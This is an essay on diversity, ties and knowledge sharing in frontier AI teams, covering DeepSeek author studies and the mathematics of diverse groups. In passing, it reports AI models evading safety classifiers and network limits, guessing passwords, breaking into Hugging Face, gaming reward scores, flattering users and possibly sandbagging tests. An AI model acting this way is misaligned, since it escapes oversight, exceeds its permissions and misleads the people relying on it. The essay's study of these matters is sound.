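# Diversity and knowledge sharing in teams that build frontier AI

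## Who works in a frontier AI team and what they need to know from one another

A frontier AI team trains, tests, secures or releases one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run some of the best-known teams. Their members include machine-learning researchers, engineers who keep large computing clusters running, biologists, security specialists, lawyers and product managers. No one on the team understands every part of the model, so its quality and safety depend partly on who the members are, how well they know each other and what knowledge they share.

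Researchers who study diversity and knowledge sharing examine how differences in background, and the working and social ties among staff, affect a group's results. These questions are old, but frontier AI companies face additional difficulties. Their methods change within months, much of their work is secret, and a misunderstanding between two groups can affect a product that a great many people use.

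### From training to release

The development of Claude Opus 5, a language model that Anthropic released in July 2026, is a fairly well-documented example to trace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report published with the model, covers its training, testing and early use. Publications from Google, OpenAI and others add detail on some of the handovers between groups, though companies divide the work differently.

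The pretraining group works first, training a large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. For Opus 5, the data consisted of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and the group filtered out duplicates and unwanted material. The people who take over the model need to learn from this group what went into the data and what was removed, because thin coverage of a language or leaked test answers are hard to diagnose from the model's outputs alone.

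The post-training group then turns the raw network into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, has summarised one published recipe in which the developers built separate scoring models for helpfulness and safety. Evaluators need this group to tell them which behaviour it rewarded, because a model can learn to get high scores from a faulty scoring system without doing the task. Evaluators who know how the scoring worked know where to look for this problem.

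The pretraining and post-training groups also work on different schedules. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who helped train open models at the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining as a few big runs a year into which every improvement has to fit, while post-training can improve more or less continuously. If post-training staff discover a data problem just after a big run, a proper fix may have to wait months, so it matters that they report it before the next run's plans are final.

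Evaluators need to know a good deal about training, but they should limit what they tell developers about the tests. Google's *Gemini* (2023) separates development evaluations, which help developers improve the model, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the development team runs for governance, and from external evaluations by independent specialists. The company kept that separation in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Developers receive the high-level findings of the assurance tests, but the evaluators withhold the individual prompts to prevent overfitting (training that raises the score on particular questions without changing the underlying behaviour). The drawback is that a developer who learns only that the model did worse on image prompts has to work out which ones and why.

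Alignment researchers check whether the model's behaviour matches what its developers intended. For Opus 5, Anthropic had experts read hundreds of transcripts and automatically screened 15% of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. Automated summaries of more than a million training transcripts showed a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently when it was unsure. Post-training staff need that finding because they can change what they reward, and product staff need it because they have to tell customers how far to trust the answers.

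Security staff protect the company's computers and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Increasingly, they also have to contain the model. Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after an accidental logout. Security engineers know which shortcuts the network would allow, but they need alignment researchers to tell them which ones a model tends to take. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, CyberScoop reported.

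Policy staff write the rules about what a model should refuse and what level of danger should delay a release. Google (2026) describes using its content policies in testing, in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and in safety filters outside the model. Trainers need to know what a rule means in borderline cases. Policy staff need trainers and testers to tell them which distinctions a filter or a scoring model can reliably detect, or they will write rules that nobody can apply.

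The product group then makes the model available to users. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026), a paper on how research and engineering jobs overlap, cites Amazon and Microsoft as companies that often place scientists inside product teams so that feedback arrives daily, and it rejects the idea that researchers simply hand off a finished model. Opus 5 shows why this might be worth the effort. When safety classifiers flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic found that this combination scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 alone, because the older model is less well aligned, but judged the whole system safer because the older model is also less capable. Someone who knew about only the classifiers or only the alignment scores would probably have missed that the combination was safer.

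Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. At Google, the assurance results go to a Responsibility & Safety Council. Under Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the evaluation team reports any breach of a danger threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders make the go/no-go decision. These people need to know what the tests found and how much the tests could have missed, which is much harder to summarize.

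It is less clear how separate the groups are in practice. Raffel, in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, thinks that semi-isolated teams build many frontier models, and he caricatures each team as convinced that its own stage matters most. But Hou (2023), in *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4*, counted 284 names across 815 role entries in OpenAI's contributor list for GPT-4, or almost three entries per person. Hou's count is unverified and dates from when OpenAI was smaller, and one person can hold three roles within the pretraining group. Lambert, drawing on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier companies, advises keeping the core modelling team small and separating only groups that do not need to design things together.

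### Backgrounds, ties and know-how

Knowledge diversity means differences among members in training, discipline, job function or work experience. A team that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons has this diversity if it includes a virologist, who can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, and an engineer who knows how to elicit the model's full abilities. Demographic diversity means differences in attributes such as gender, age, ethnicity or nationality. Five evaluators from five countries who all took the same machine-learning degree are demographically diverse but, judged by their degrees, not very diverse in knowledge. The two kinds of diversity overlap in practice. If one of those evaluators is Korean, for example, they may be the only one to notice that the model is rude in Korean.

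People with different training can use the same words to mean different things. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School observed that team members rarely discuss such differences, and so make false assumptions about each other's time frames, status and jargon. She was speaking of organisations in general, but in a frontier AI team, "the model passed" could mean to one person that it stayed under a threshold and to another that it is safe to ship. Differences can also line up and split a team along a faultline, for example when all the engineers are also the newcomers.

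A tie is a working or social relationship between two people. It is strong when they are in frequent contact and trust each other, like a pretraining researcher and a cluster engineer who have worked several difficult weekends together to keep the same training runs going. It is weak when they are only occasionally in contact. For example, a security engineer who once met an alignment researcher at a review, and could message her about an odd network log, has a weak tie to her.

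Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. An experienced researcher may see at a glance which bump in a training curve to ignore, without being able to give a rule for it. Lambert thinks the best employees will more or less inevitably have a lot of tacit knowledge, but that reducing it is worth the effort. His own project, which was not run at a frontier company, gives a rough idea of the value of written knowledge. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, had more than 20 authors and took from mid-July to late November 2024. He estimates that two to four engineers could now apply the published methods. Tacit knowledge explains only part of the difference in team size, because the original team also had to run hundreds of experiments that nobody needs to repeat.

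Knowledge sharing means passing on what one person knows in a form that another can use, whether through talk, documents, code or working side by side. It can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. Before publishing its findings on Opus 5, Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal Slack channels and asked it to compare a near-final draft with what staff had been discussing. The comparison showed that the draft understated internal measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later retracted, and left out internal reports about the model's handling of other AI agents. This was an ordinary gap, in that some employees had information that had not fully reached the draft. A model from the same company is hardly an independent reviewer, but Anthropic revised the text in response.

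To share knowledge, a team member has to know whom to ask and feel able to admit a doubt without being punished. Knowing whom to ask is easier in a group with good transactive memory (shared knowledge of which member knows what). Researchers call the second condition psychological safety. Status also affects whether a team uses what its members know. Melissa Valentine of Stanford told the same National Academies workshop about data scientists who worked closely with users but had less power than others in an interdisciplinary team, and who had to compromise on analytical practices they thought important.

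### Quality and safety as separate results

To say whether diversity helps, one must first specify the outcome it is meant to improve. Quality outcomes include model performance, speed of development and research output. Safety outcomes include the hazards a team finds before release, biased outputs, incidents after release, and the time it takes to respond to a warning.

A team can do well on quality and badly on safety, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its public account, OpenAI said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in comparison tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while,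 but no test in the release process tracked it. Interconnects puts the number of signals in a review like this in the hundreds, so OpenAI was measuring quality thoroughly, and it had to weigh the testers' unease against a great many good scores.

Helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict directly. In Google's automated tests, reported in *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini 2.5 Flash did 13.6% better than Gemini 1.5 Flash on helpfulness and following instructions, but its policy violations rose by 1.1% on text in languages other than English and by 6.4% on image prompts. Google had trained the newer models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and a model that refuses less will also answer more harmful requests. Google's reviewers judged that the apparent safety losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This is the company's own assessment, though it may well be right.

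The feedback differs too, because a drop in a coding score shows up the same day, whereas a hazard may go unnoticed until an unusual user or an attacker finds it. A team can also respond too slowly after someone has detected a problem, as when OpenAI failed to act on warning signs that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), preceded the July break-in. In principle, a cautious team might instead find every serious hazard but release its model late, and few people might want it.

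Hazard counts are especially easy to misread. A team that reports forty problems may have built a worse model than a team that reports ten, or it may have searched more thoroughly.

### Why the question is hard to study

Companies disclose little about who is in these teams, and Lambert calls their structure "a closely guarded secret". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld technical details on grounds of competition and safety. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) names leads for pretraining research, optimisation, alignment data, research engineering, and deployment research and evaluations. Outsiders can look up where the people on such a credits page studied, but they can't see who talks to whom or whose objections influence decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside checks on the safety claims of frontier developers require deep, secure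 access to non-public information, and research on their teams is limited by the same lack of access.

Serious incidents are also few. To take invented figures, suppose that one release in ten leads to a serious incident, and that some change in a team's membership would halve the risk. Over twenty releases each, teams without the change would have two incidents on average and teams with it would have one. But in almost four such comparisons out of ten, the safer teams would by chance have at least as many incidents as the others. Companies would need far more comparable releases than they have made to detect even a halving of risk.

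Nobody assigns people to frontier teams at random, which also makes the effects of diversity hard to isolate. Valentine noted that temporary interdisciplinary teams commonly form through members' professional networks. The same process then shapes both a team's composition and the ties within it, so it is hard to credit a result to one of them. A rich company can afford both wide recruitment and better testing, which would make diversity look protective even if it did nothing. A project in trouble may call in specialists from all over the company, which would make diversity look harmful. Experiments can avoid this by assigning members at random, but they usually study students or staff in other fields, so their results apply to a frontier company only by analogy.

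The evidence is too thin to settle which of three views about what matters most is right. The first is that varied membership matters most, because people with different backgrounds notice different problems and so build better models and catch more hazards. The second is that shared background and close ties matter most, because people who already understand and trust each other pass on tacit knowledge faster and make fewer coordination mistakes. The third is that communication and authority matter more than who is on the team, and that results depend mainly on whether a member can raise a concern and whether it reaches someone with the power to stop the work.

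## What studies of authors and careers show about frontier AI teams

Some of the most detailed public evidence about who works in a frontier AI team comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that credits many staff by name on its technical papers. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that the company said did about as well on reasoning tasks as a version of OpenAI's o1. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's papers. Amy Zegart works on technology policy at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston was then a master's student at Stanford. They wanted to know whether the United States was losing its lead in AI talent, so they focused on the countries where people had studied and worked. They give no figures for gender, age or academic discipline.

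### From author lists to careers

Zegart and Johnston collected 223 names from the combined author lists of five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and January 2025. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, an open research catalogue with a profile for every author that lists their publications, their citations and the institutions printed beside their name. They found 211 of the people, 201 of whom had at least one known institution. Scripts then put each person's institutions in date order, so a career might be recorded as China, United States, China.

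The author lists include many people who would not normally count as researchers. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors and separately thanked 53 people in business, compliance, design and data annotation (labelling examples for training). Forty of those 53 became authors on later papers. By the V3 paper of December 2024, DeepSeek had 197 authors, with 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two in more than one category. Some of the team's apparent growth therefore comes from DeepSeek crediting more of its staff as authors.

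In the 2025 results, 111 of the 201 people (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 197 had at least one Chinese affiliation. Forty-nine had a US affiliation at some point, 31 of them for only one year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and three were still there. Zegart and Johnston also identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who appeared on all five papers, nearly all of them in research and engineering. Half of the Key Team members with known institutions (14 of 28) had spent part of their careers outside China, compared with 45% of the whole pool, so they were no more likely than the pool as a whole to have spent their entire careers in China.

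The Hoover Institution published the pair's update in June 2026. It covers 356 authors across seven papers, including those for V3.2 and V4. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty people had a US affiliation, and most of them now work in China. Among internationally mobile authors, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had also left. Length of stay did not predict whether someone returned.

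The 70.3% figure comes from a sample of people who had all worked on a DeepSeek paper. DeepSeek has its head office in Hangzhou, so most of them were bound to end up in China, and the figure should not be read as a return rate. Measuring how many Chinese researchers leave America requires starting with people who are there and following them over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) did this by updating an older dataset of 675 leading AI researchers. The Economist reports that it found 87% of a sample of Chinese-born, US-based authors from the 2019 NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference, were still in the United States in 2025. The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had gone back rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Even so, Zegart and Johnston's description of American universities as stepping stones fits the people DeepSeek hired much better than it fits Chinese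 researchers in America as a whole.

### Are these the right people?

An affiliation on a paper can reflect a full doctorate or a summer visit. The Economist found that none of the 18 people DeepSeek named as core contributors on the R1 paper had a degree from outside China. Yet Zegart and Johnston list foreign affiliations for at least four of them, including Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Michigan. Both could be right if these people were visitors or collaborators. OpenAlex may also have mixed up two people with the same name.

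*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) separates two kinds of error. A catalogue can merge several people into one profile, which inflates that profile's citations, or split one person's work across several profiles. Merging happens more often with Chinese names, because different names in Chinese characters can become identical in the Latin alphabet. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a bibliometric study, gives the example of a single OpenAlex profile with 19,030 publications, more than anyone could write. OpenAlex also has gaps in its coverage of Chinese-language work, and *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) describes papers for which OpenAlex had recorded only the first author.

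*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) is more reassuring. It checked 100 OpenAlex profiles by hand and found that 96 were correct. However, its sample was scientists who had published at two big machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese researchers took part. The same accuracy may not hold for DeepSeek's author list, which is one of the hardest cases for name-matching.

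Zegart and Johnston's list of US affiliations suggests that some errors remain, because it includes Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Houston. AI researchers sometimes work with hospitals and drug companies, but this many would be surprising in a group of 49 people who went on to build language models. Matching one paper to the wrong person is enough to credit them with a year in the US that they never had, and most of the 49 had only one.

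Merged profiles would overstate how international DeepSeek's team is, and split profiles would understate it. The finding that a large part of the team had only worked and studied in China would probably hold despite either error. I wouldn't rely on smaller differences, such as the fall from 55.2% to 53.5% between the two editions.

The update again counts 31 people in the Key Team, who now appear on all seven papers. If the counting rules were the same, these must be the same 31 people, because anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. That would make the core team impressively stable. But the 2025 edition lists 14 of the 31 as having wholly Chinese careers and the 2026 edition lists only ten, even though the number with known affiliations can hardly have fallen much. It seems more likely that the data or the rules changed than that four people went abroad, and Johnston and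 Zegart say they used a stricter inclusion criterion the second time.

### Citations and the comparison with OpenAI

Press coverage of R1 often described DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. To check this, Zegart and Johnston compared the staff's citation records with those of the 265 people who wrote OpenAI's system card for o1. They also give the h-index, which is 10 for someone with ten papers cited at least ten times each.

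| Group, early 2025 | Mean citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Key Team | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| DeepSeek authors with a US affiliation | 2,200 | 565 | 12 |
| OpenAI o1 authors | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

The typical OpenAI author had more citations than the typical DeepSeek author, and a slightly lower h-index. DeepSeek's Key Team had higher medians than OpenAI's authors, as Zegart and Johnston stress, but this compares DeepSeek's inner circle with everyone on OpenAI's list. An OpenAI inner circle might well have had higher medians than the full list too. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* made the comparison even more lopsided by setting the Key Team's mean of 1,554 citations against OpenAI's median of 338. OpenAI's mean was nearly three times the Key Team's.

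OpenAI's mean citation count is far above its median because a few of its authors are cited very heavily. Zegart and Johnston think DeepSeek's more even distribution might be an organisational strength. I don't see much reason to believe this, since a frontier company might need a handful of exceptional researchers, and the figures don't show which distribution works better.

A citation count measures how often later papers have referred to someone's published work. It tends to rise with age and varies a lot between fields. Every author of a paper gets the same credit, so a person who labelled data for V3 gets as many citations from that paper as the person who designed the model. Keeping a training run going, writing good internal tools or spotting a flaw in an evaluation earns no citations unless someone publishes a paper about it. This is a particular problem for OpenAI, which withholds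 many technical details of its models, so some of its employees' best work will never be cited.

Success also feeds back into the numbers. In the 2026 update, DeepSeek's median had risen from 249 to 681 and the Key Team's had reached about 1,200. Johnston and Zegart put this down partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. The later figures therefore can't explain why DeepSeek succeeded, because they are partly a result of it. (The update also puts the Key Team's earlier median at roughly 700, where the original paper had 501, which is another sign that the two editions are not strictly comparable.)

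The 2025 figures are a better guide to people's earlier work because Zegart and Johnston collected them within weeks of R1's release. The median DeepSeek author had 24 publications, and the median Key Team member had 51. Even allowing for some merged profiles, this is decent evidence that the core team was not made up of beginners.

OhmyNews' *중국의 인재 파이프라인, 미국이 배우기 시작했다*, a Korean article about the update, gives a new mean of 2,481 citations and a new median of 100.5 for OpenAI as well. Both are far below the 2025 figures. People's citation totals almost never fall, so the newer comparison must involve a different set of OpenAI authors or a different way of matching them, and the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI's staff became less accomplished.

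Among DeepSeek's authors, those with a US affiliation had about twice the median citations of the whole pool. Time in the US may have made them better researchers, but stronger students may also have been more likely to go, and those who went may be older. Name-matching errors alone could produce the same pattern, because a profile that merges two people tends to list more countries and more citations than either person's own profile would.

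### Figures from other companies

Zegart and Johnston published only citation figures for the o1 authors and did not trace those people's careers in the same way. We therefore have only patchy evidence, and no direct comparison between a leading American team and a leading Chinese one.

The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Its count includes marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers, so the share among the people who trained the model could be quite different. A leaked list of the recruits to Meta's "superintelligence lab" in June 2025 described half of them as being from China. A leaked list is much weaker evidence than a company's own figures. "From China" might refer to birth, citizenship or education, and a new lab's first recruits may not resemble the rest of Meta's AI staff.

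Better figures exist for the whole field, but they don't reliably show the make-up of a single company. The Economist also sampled almost 4,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and found that roughly 35% of those at American institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree. That is more than twice the 15% for the GPT-5 team, even though the 15% counts degrees at any level. Part of the gap is presumably due to the marketing and design staff. The Economist also warns that Chinese researchers may have stronger incentives to present at the conference, and that America's leading talent increasingly works in secretive companies.

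The same caution applies to a larger study by Carnegie China, which shows which countries researchers work in but not who works with whom on a team. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, China employed 27.1% of top AI researchers in 2022 and 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) gives the sample as 10,280 authors, or about 40% of those with papers at NeurIPS 2025.

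None of these studies gives a breakdown of nationality or training for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, or the gender balance at any frontier company. Some figures may be available in other forms, since British law, for example, requires large employers to report their gender pay gaps. But a company-wide pay gap would not show how many women work on reinforcement learning or evaluations, which researchers would need to know to study the teams.

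Coverage of discipline is hardly better. DeepSeek's contributor labels and OpenAI's credit pages record what people do rather than what they studied, and someone who works on evaluations might have trained as a physicist, a linguist or a nurse. Citations are only a crude measure of seniority, and DeepSeek's "core contributor" label reflects standing on one project more than experience.

There are many accounts of people leaving frontier AI teams but no figures for turnover rates. The Business Times' *归国者*, a report on researchers returning to China, names a former Google DeepMind vice-president who joined ByteDance, an OpenAI agent researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist, and a former reinforcement-learning lead on Gemini who went to Alibaba. Losing people like this could matter a lot to a team, especially if much of what they know is tacit. But calculating a turnover rate also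 requires knowing how many people stayed. Repeated author lists can give a rough idea of this, as with DeepSeek's 31, but a company may keep crediting people for earlier work after they have left.

### What composition can explain

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a team whose members trained and worked largely in one country can reach the frontier, or at least get very close to it. This is a fairly narrow result, but it means that building such a model doesn't require a staff drawn from all over the world, or one that mostly passed through American universities.

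Zegart and Johnston studied DeepSeek because it had succeeded, so their findings don't show that such a team does better than a mixed one. Other Chinese AI companies hire from the same universities, and presumably some of them have produced mediocre models, but nobody in this literature has traced their authors. Without studying the failures, we can't tell whether the composition of DeepSeek's team helped, hurt or made no difference.

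DeepSeek's later record supports the same conclusion. The share of its authors with wholly Chinese careers barely changed between early 2025 and spring 2026, while the company lost ground to its rivals. R1 had roughly matched o1 on reasoning, whereas V4 trailed its American competitors on benchmarks when it came out in April 2026, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The comparison is rough, because reasoning is only part of performance and the competitors had changed too. Still, DeepSeek had much the same mix of people when it nearly matched its rivals as when it fell behind, so something other than the mix must account for a good part of the difference.

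Money and computing power could also explain a team's performance, but outsiders know little about either. DeepSeek's widely repeated figure of about $6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, and Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. When estimates of a team's spending differ by a factor of about eighty, outsiders cannot work out how much of its performance came from who was on it. That would require comparing many teams with similar resources and different members, which is why the pooled research on diversity and performance relies on other fields.

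Zegart and Johnston described composition by the locations of institutions, not by nationality, and neither is a good guide to expertise. The 211 authors they studied had links to 499 institutions, 368 of them in China. A chip specialist from one of those institutions and a compliance lawyer from another might share a first language but almost no professional knowledge. In the previous section's terms, a team like this can have little demographic diversity by nationality but a great deal of knowledge diversity.

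People who think shared background matters most and people who favour varied membership can both find support in DeepSeek. The number of authors with links to Tsinghua University rose from 16 to 46 in a year, according to OhmyNews. Half of the original Key Team also had some affiliation abroad. The author lists can't settle the question, because they don't show whether the Tsinghua graduates had met before joining, or whether the people who had been abroad brought back anything that the others used. The V3 paper has 197 authors, which makes 19,306 possible pairs of colleagues, and its author list doesn't distinguish the pairs who will have worked together every day from the many who will never have spoken.

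Author lists are even less informative about safety. None of DeepSeek's contributor categories refers to safety testing or security, although some of the compliance staff may do related work. OpenAI's 265 names come from a system card, which is partly a safety document, so they may include more evaluators than the lists in DeepSeek's technical papers. Readers can't tell from either company's lists who looked for hazards, what they found, or whether anyone delayed a release because of it. They also can't tell whether a tester argued for a delay and was overruled, and the people involved may not be listed at all.

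## The case for teams with varied backgrounds

There is little direct evidence from frontier AI companies, so the case for varied teams rests mostly on mathematics, simulations and studies of other kinds of groups. The basic idea is that people with different training make different mistakes. Suppose a model does badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, which would normally be reassuring. An engineer might suspect poor prompting, a biologist might notice that the questions left out the steps that are hardest in a real laboratory, and an alignment researcher might wonder whether the model had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Each could easily miss what the other two saw, and a team of three engineers might miss the last two possibilities.

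Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, is the best-known advocate of this view. He argued in *Making the Difference* (2007) that people with diverse tools can outperform people with high individual ability at prediction and problem solving. Their errors can cancel out when they make predictions, and one person can pick up where another got stuck on a problem, so they may achieve more by combining their tools than by using them separately.

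### When errors cancel

Page's diversity prediction theorem applies when a group uses the average of its members' estimates. The squared error of that average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates (how widely the estimates spread around their average).

Suppose three evaluators estimate how many of a model's next 1,000 answers will break the company's rules, and the true number turns out to be 40. They guess 30, 40 and 65. Their average is 45, which is off by 5, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 625, which average 241.67. The estimates lie 15, 5 and 20 away from 45, which gives a variance of 216.67. So:

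25 = 241.67 − 216.67

This is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers and no experiment could refute it. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes that, as a result, a group can expect to do better with the average answer than with one member's answer picked at random. The average can still be worse than the best member's answer, as in this example, where the evaluator who guessed 40 was exactly right and the group was not.

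More variety doesn't always mean less error, because changing one estimate changes both the variance and the average individual error. If the third evaluator had guessed 95 instead of 65, the variance would have risen by 600 and the average individual error by 800, so the group's squared error would have risen from 25 to 225. Adding variety helps only when the variance rises by more than the average individual error does. It can help even when it replaces a good estimate with a worse one. If the second evaluator had guessed 25 instead of 40, the group's average would have been exactly 40, the correct value.

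*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) quotes a lecture in which Page mistakenly told his audience that a large collective error requires low diversity. With guesses of 30, 40 and 95, the error and the diversity are both large. The paper also quotes a more careful passage from Page's book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he writes that picking the three most diverse people makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

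Agreement doesn't improve the group's estimate either. If the three evaluators talked and settled on 45, their average individual error would fall from 241.67 to 25, but the group's error would stay at 25. They might well still feel more confident. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), a study of groups of AI models, cites research on people by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) in which social influence made opinions less diverse and increased confidence without improving accuracy. This is a reason to have evaluators write down their estimates before they meet.

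### How far errors overlap

A manager who is putting a team together can't know which errors will cancel, but may have some idea of how far people's errors tend to coincide. The correlation ρ (rho) measures this. At ρ = 0, one person's error is no guide to another's, and at ρ = 1 everyone makes the same error. Take n people whose errors have the same variance σ² and the same correlation with one another, and who have no general tendency to guess too high or too low. The variance of their average is then:

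σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

This is a special case of a formula in lecture slides by Page. Adding people shrinks the second term in the brackets but leaves the first unchanged.

With five people, the variance is 0.68σ² at ρ = 0.6 and 0.36σ² at ρ = 0.2, so lowering ρ roughly halves it. Hiring more people of the same kind helps much less. At ρ = 0.6, however large the team is, the variance can't fall below 0.6σ², which two people reach at ρ = 0.2.

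Page's full formula also includes a term for bias, which is error in the same direction across the whole group. If everyone in a field underestimates how fast models improve, averaging their forecasts won't correct the error.

The claim that different backgrounds lower ρ needs evidence, and one experiment has measured this among AI engineers. Two people with different degrees may still make the same mistakes if they have read the same papers and rely on the same tests. AI models offer a loose analogy. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that the outputs of models from the same family correlate substantially more than those of models from different families. A shared education might have a similar effect on people, although they also learn a good deal after they graduate.

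Independence matters even more when a team is looking for hazards, because it may take only one person to spot a problem. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of catching a given hazard. All five will miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) if they are independent, but 70% of the time if they think identically. Five independent reviewers who each caught only 7% of hazards would do as well as the five identical ones, so even a much weaker reviewer can be worth hiring if they look in different places.

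Real teams will miss more than 17% of hazards, because some hazards are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose that half of all hazards are invisible to all five reviewers, and that each reviewer independently catches 60% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 30% overall, but the team misses about 51%. Hiring people with more varied backgrounds would help only if some of them could see hazards in the invisible half.

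The calculation also assumes that the team acts on a single warning. If it acted only when at least three of the five reviewers agreed, it would act on about 16% of hazards with independent reviewers and 30% with identical ones, so variety would make the team less safe. Acting on every warning also leads to more false alarms when reviewers are independent. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of harmless behaviours, five independent reviewers will flag about 41% of them, compared with 10% for five identical reviewers.

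Groups of AI models show a similar trade-off. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, groups that mixed more types of model gained more from working together on average, but they were worse at preserving their best member's answer. The mix made a difference only because it produced more distinct first answers. When no model started with the right answer, groups with more varied answers gained more, and human groups showed the same pattern. If this carries over to teams that build frontier AI, a varied team is most useful on problems that none of its members can solve alone, and it needs a way to recognise when one of them already has the answer.

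### Can varied solvers beat the ablest?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants, all capable, with scores from 60% to 90%. It could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 people at random. The paper gives conditions under which the random 20 do better at solving problems.

Its evidence came partly from a computer simulation. Hong and Page placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each one a random value between 0 and 100. The "agents" were simple search rules that looked for high values. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11), for example, checks the point one step ahead, then four steps ahead, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when all three checks fail. Agents worked in relay, each starting where the last one got stuck, and the group stopped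 only when none of its members could find an improvement. These are the average values that the groups reached over 50 trials:

| Set-up | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, looking up to 12 steps ahead | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty agents, looking up to 12 steps ahead | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten agents, looking up to 20 steps ahead | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Hong and Page say the random group did better because the best agents had similar rules and so got stuck in the same places. The best agents were more varied in the groups of twenty than in the groups of ten, and the random group's lead was smaller with twenty.

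However, the agents barely differed in ability. In one of Hong and Page's runs, the best of the 1,320 possible agents scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The values on the circle were random, so finding one high value didn't help an agent find the next, which left very little room for expertise. Engineering problems usually have more structure. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* notes that random groups tend to be more varied than expert groups when values change sharply enough from one solution to the next and there are many possible ways to search.

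The value of diversity also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research finding that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. This suggests that a frontier AI team might want a varied group to forecast what a model will do, and its most capable engineers to fix a training run that keeps crashing.

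Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

- No agent ever makes a solution worse.
- No agent always finds the best solution.
- Wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on it.
- One agent performs better on average than all the others.

As in the simulation, the group stops only when every member is stuck. It then follows that, at some group size, agents drawn at random will outperform the same number of top performers picked from a larger draw. Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

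In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, showed that the theorem was false as published. In her counterexample, two middling solutions have the same value. One agent moves from the first to the second, another moves back, and nobody ever reaches the best solution. Adding the assumption that no two solutions have the same value fixes the theorem, but she thought the corrected version was trivial.

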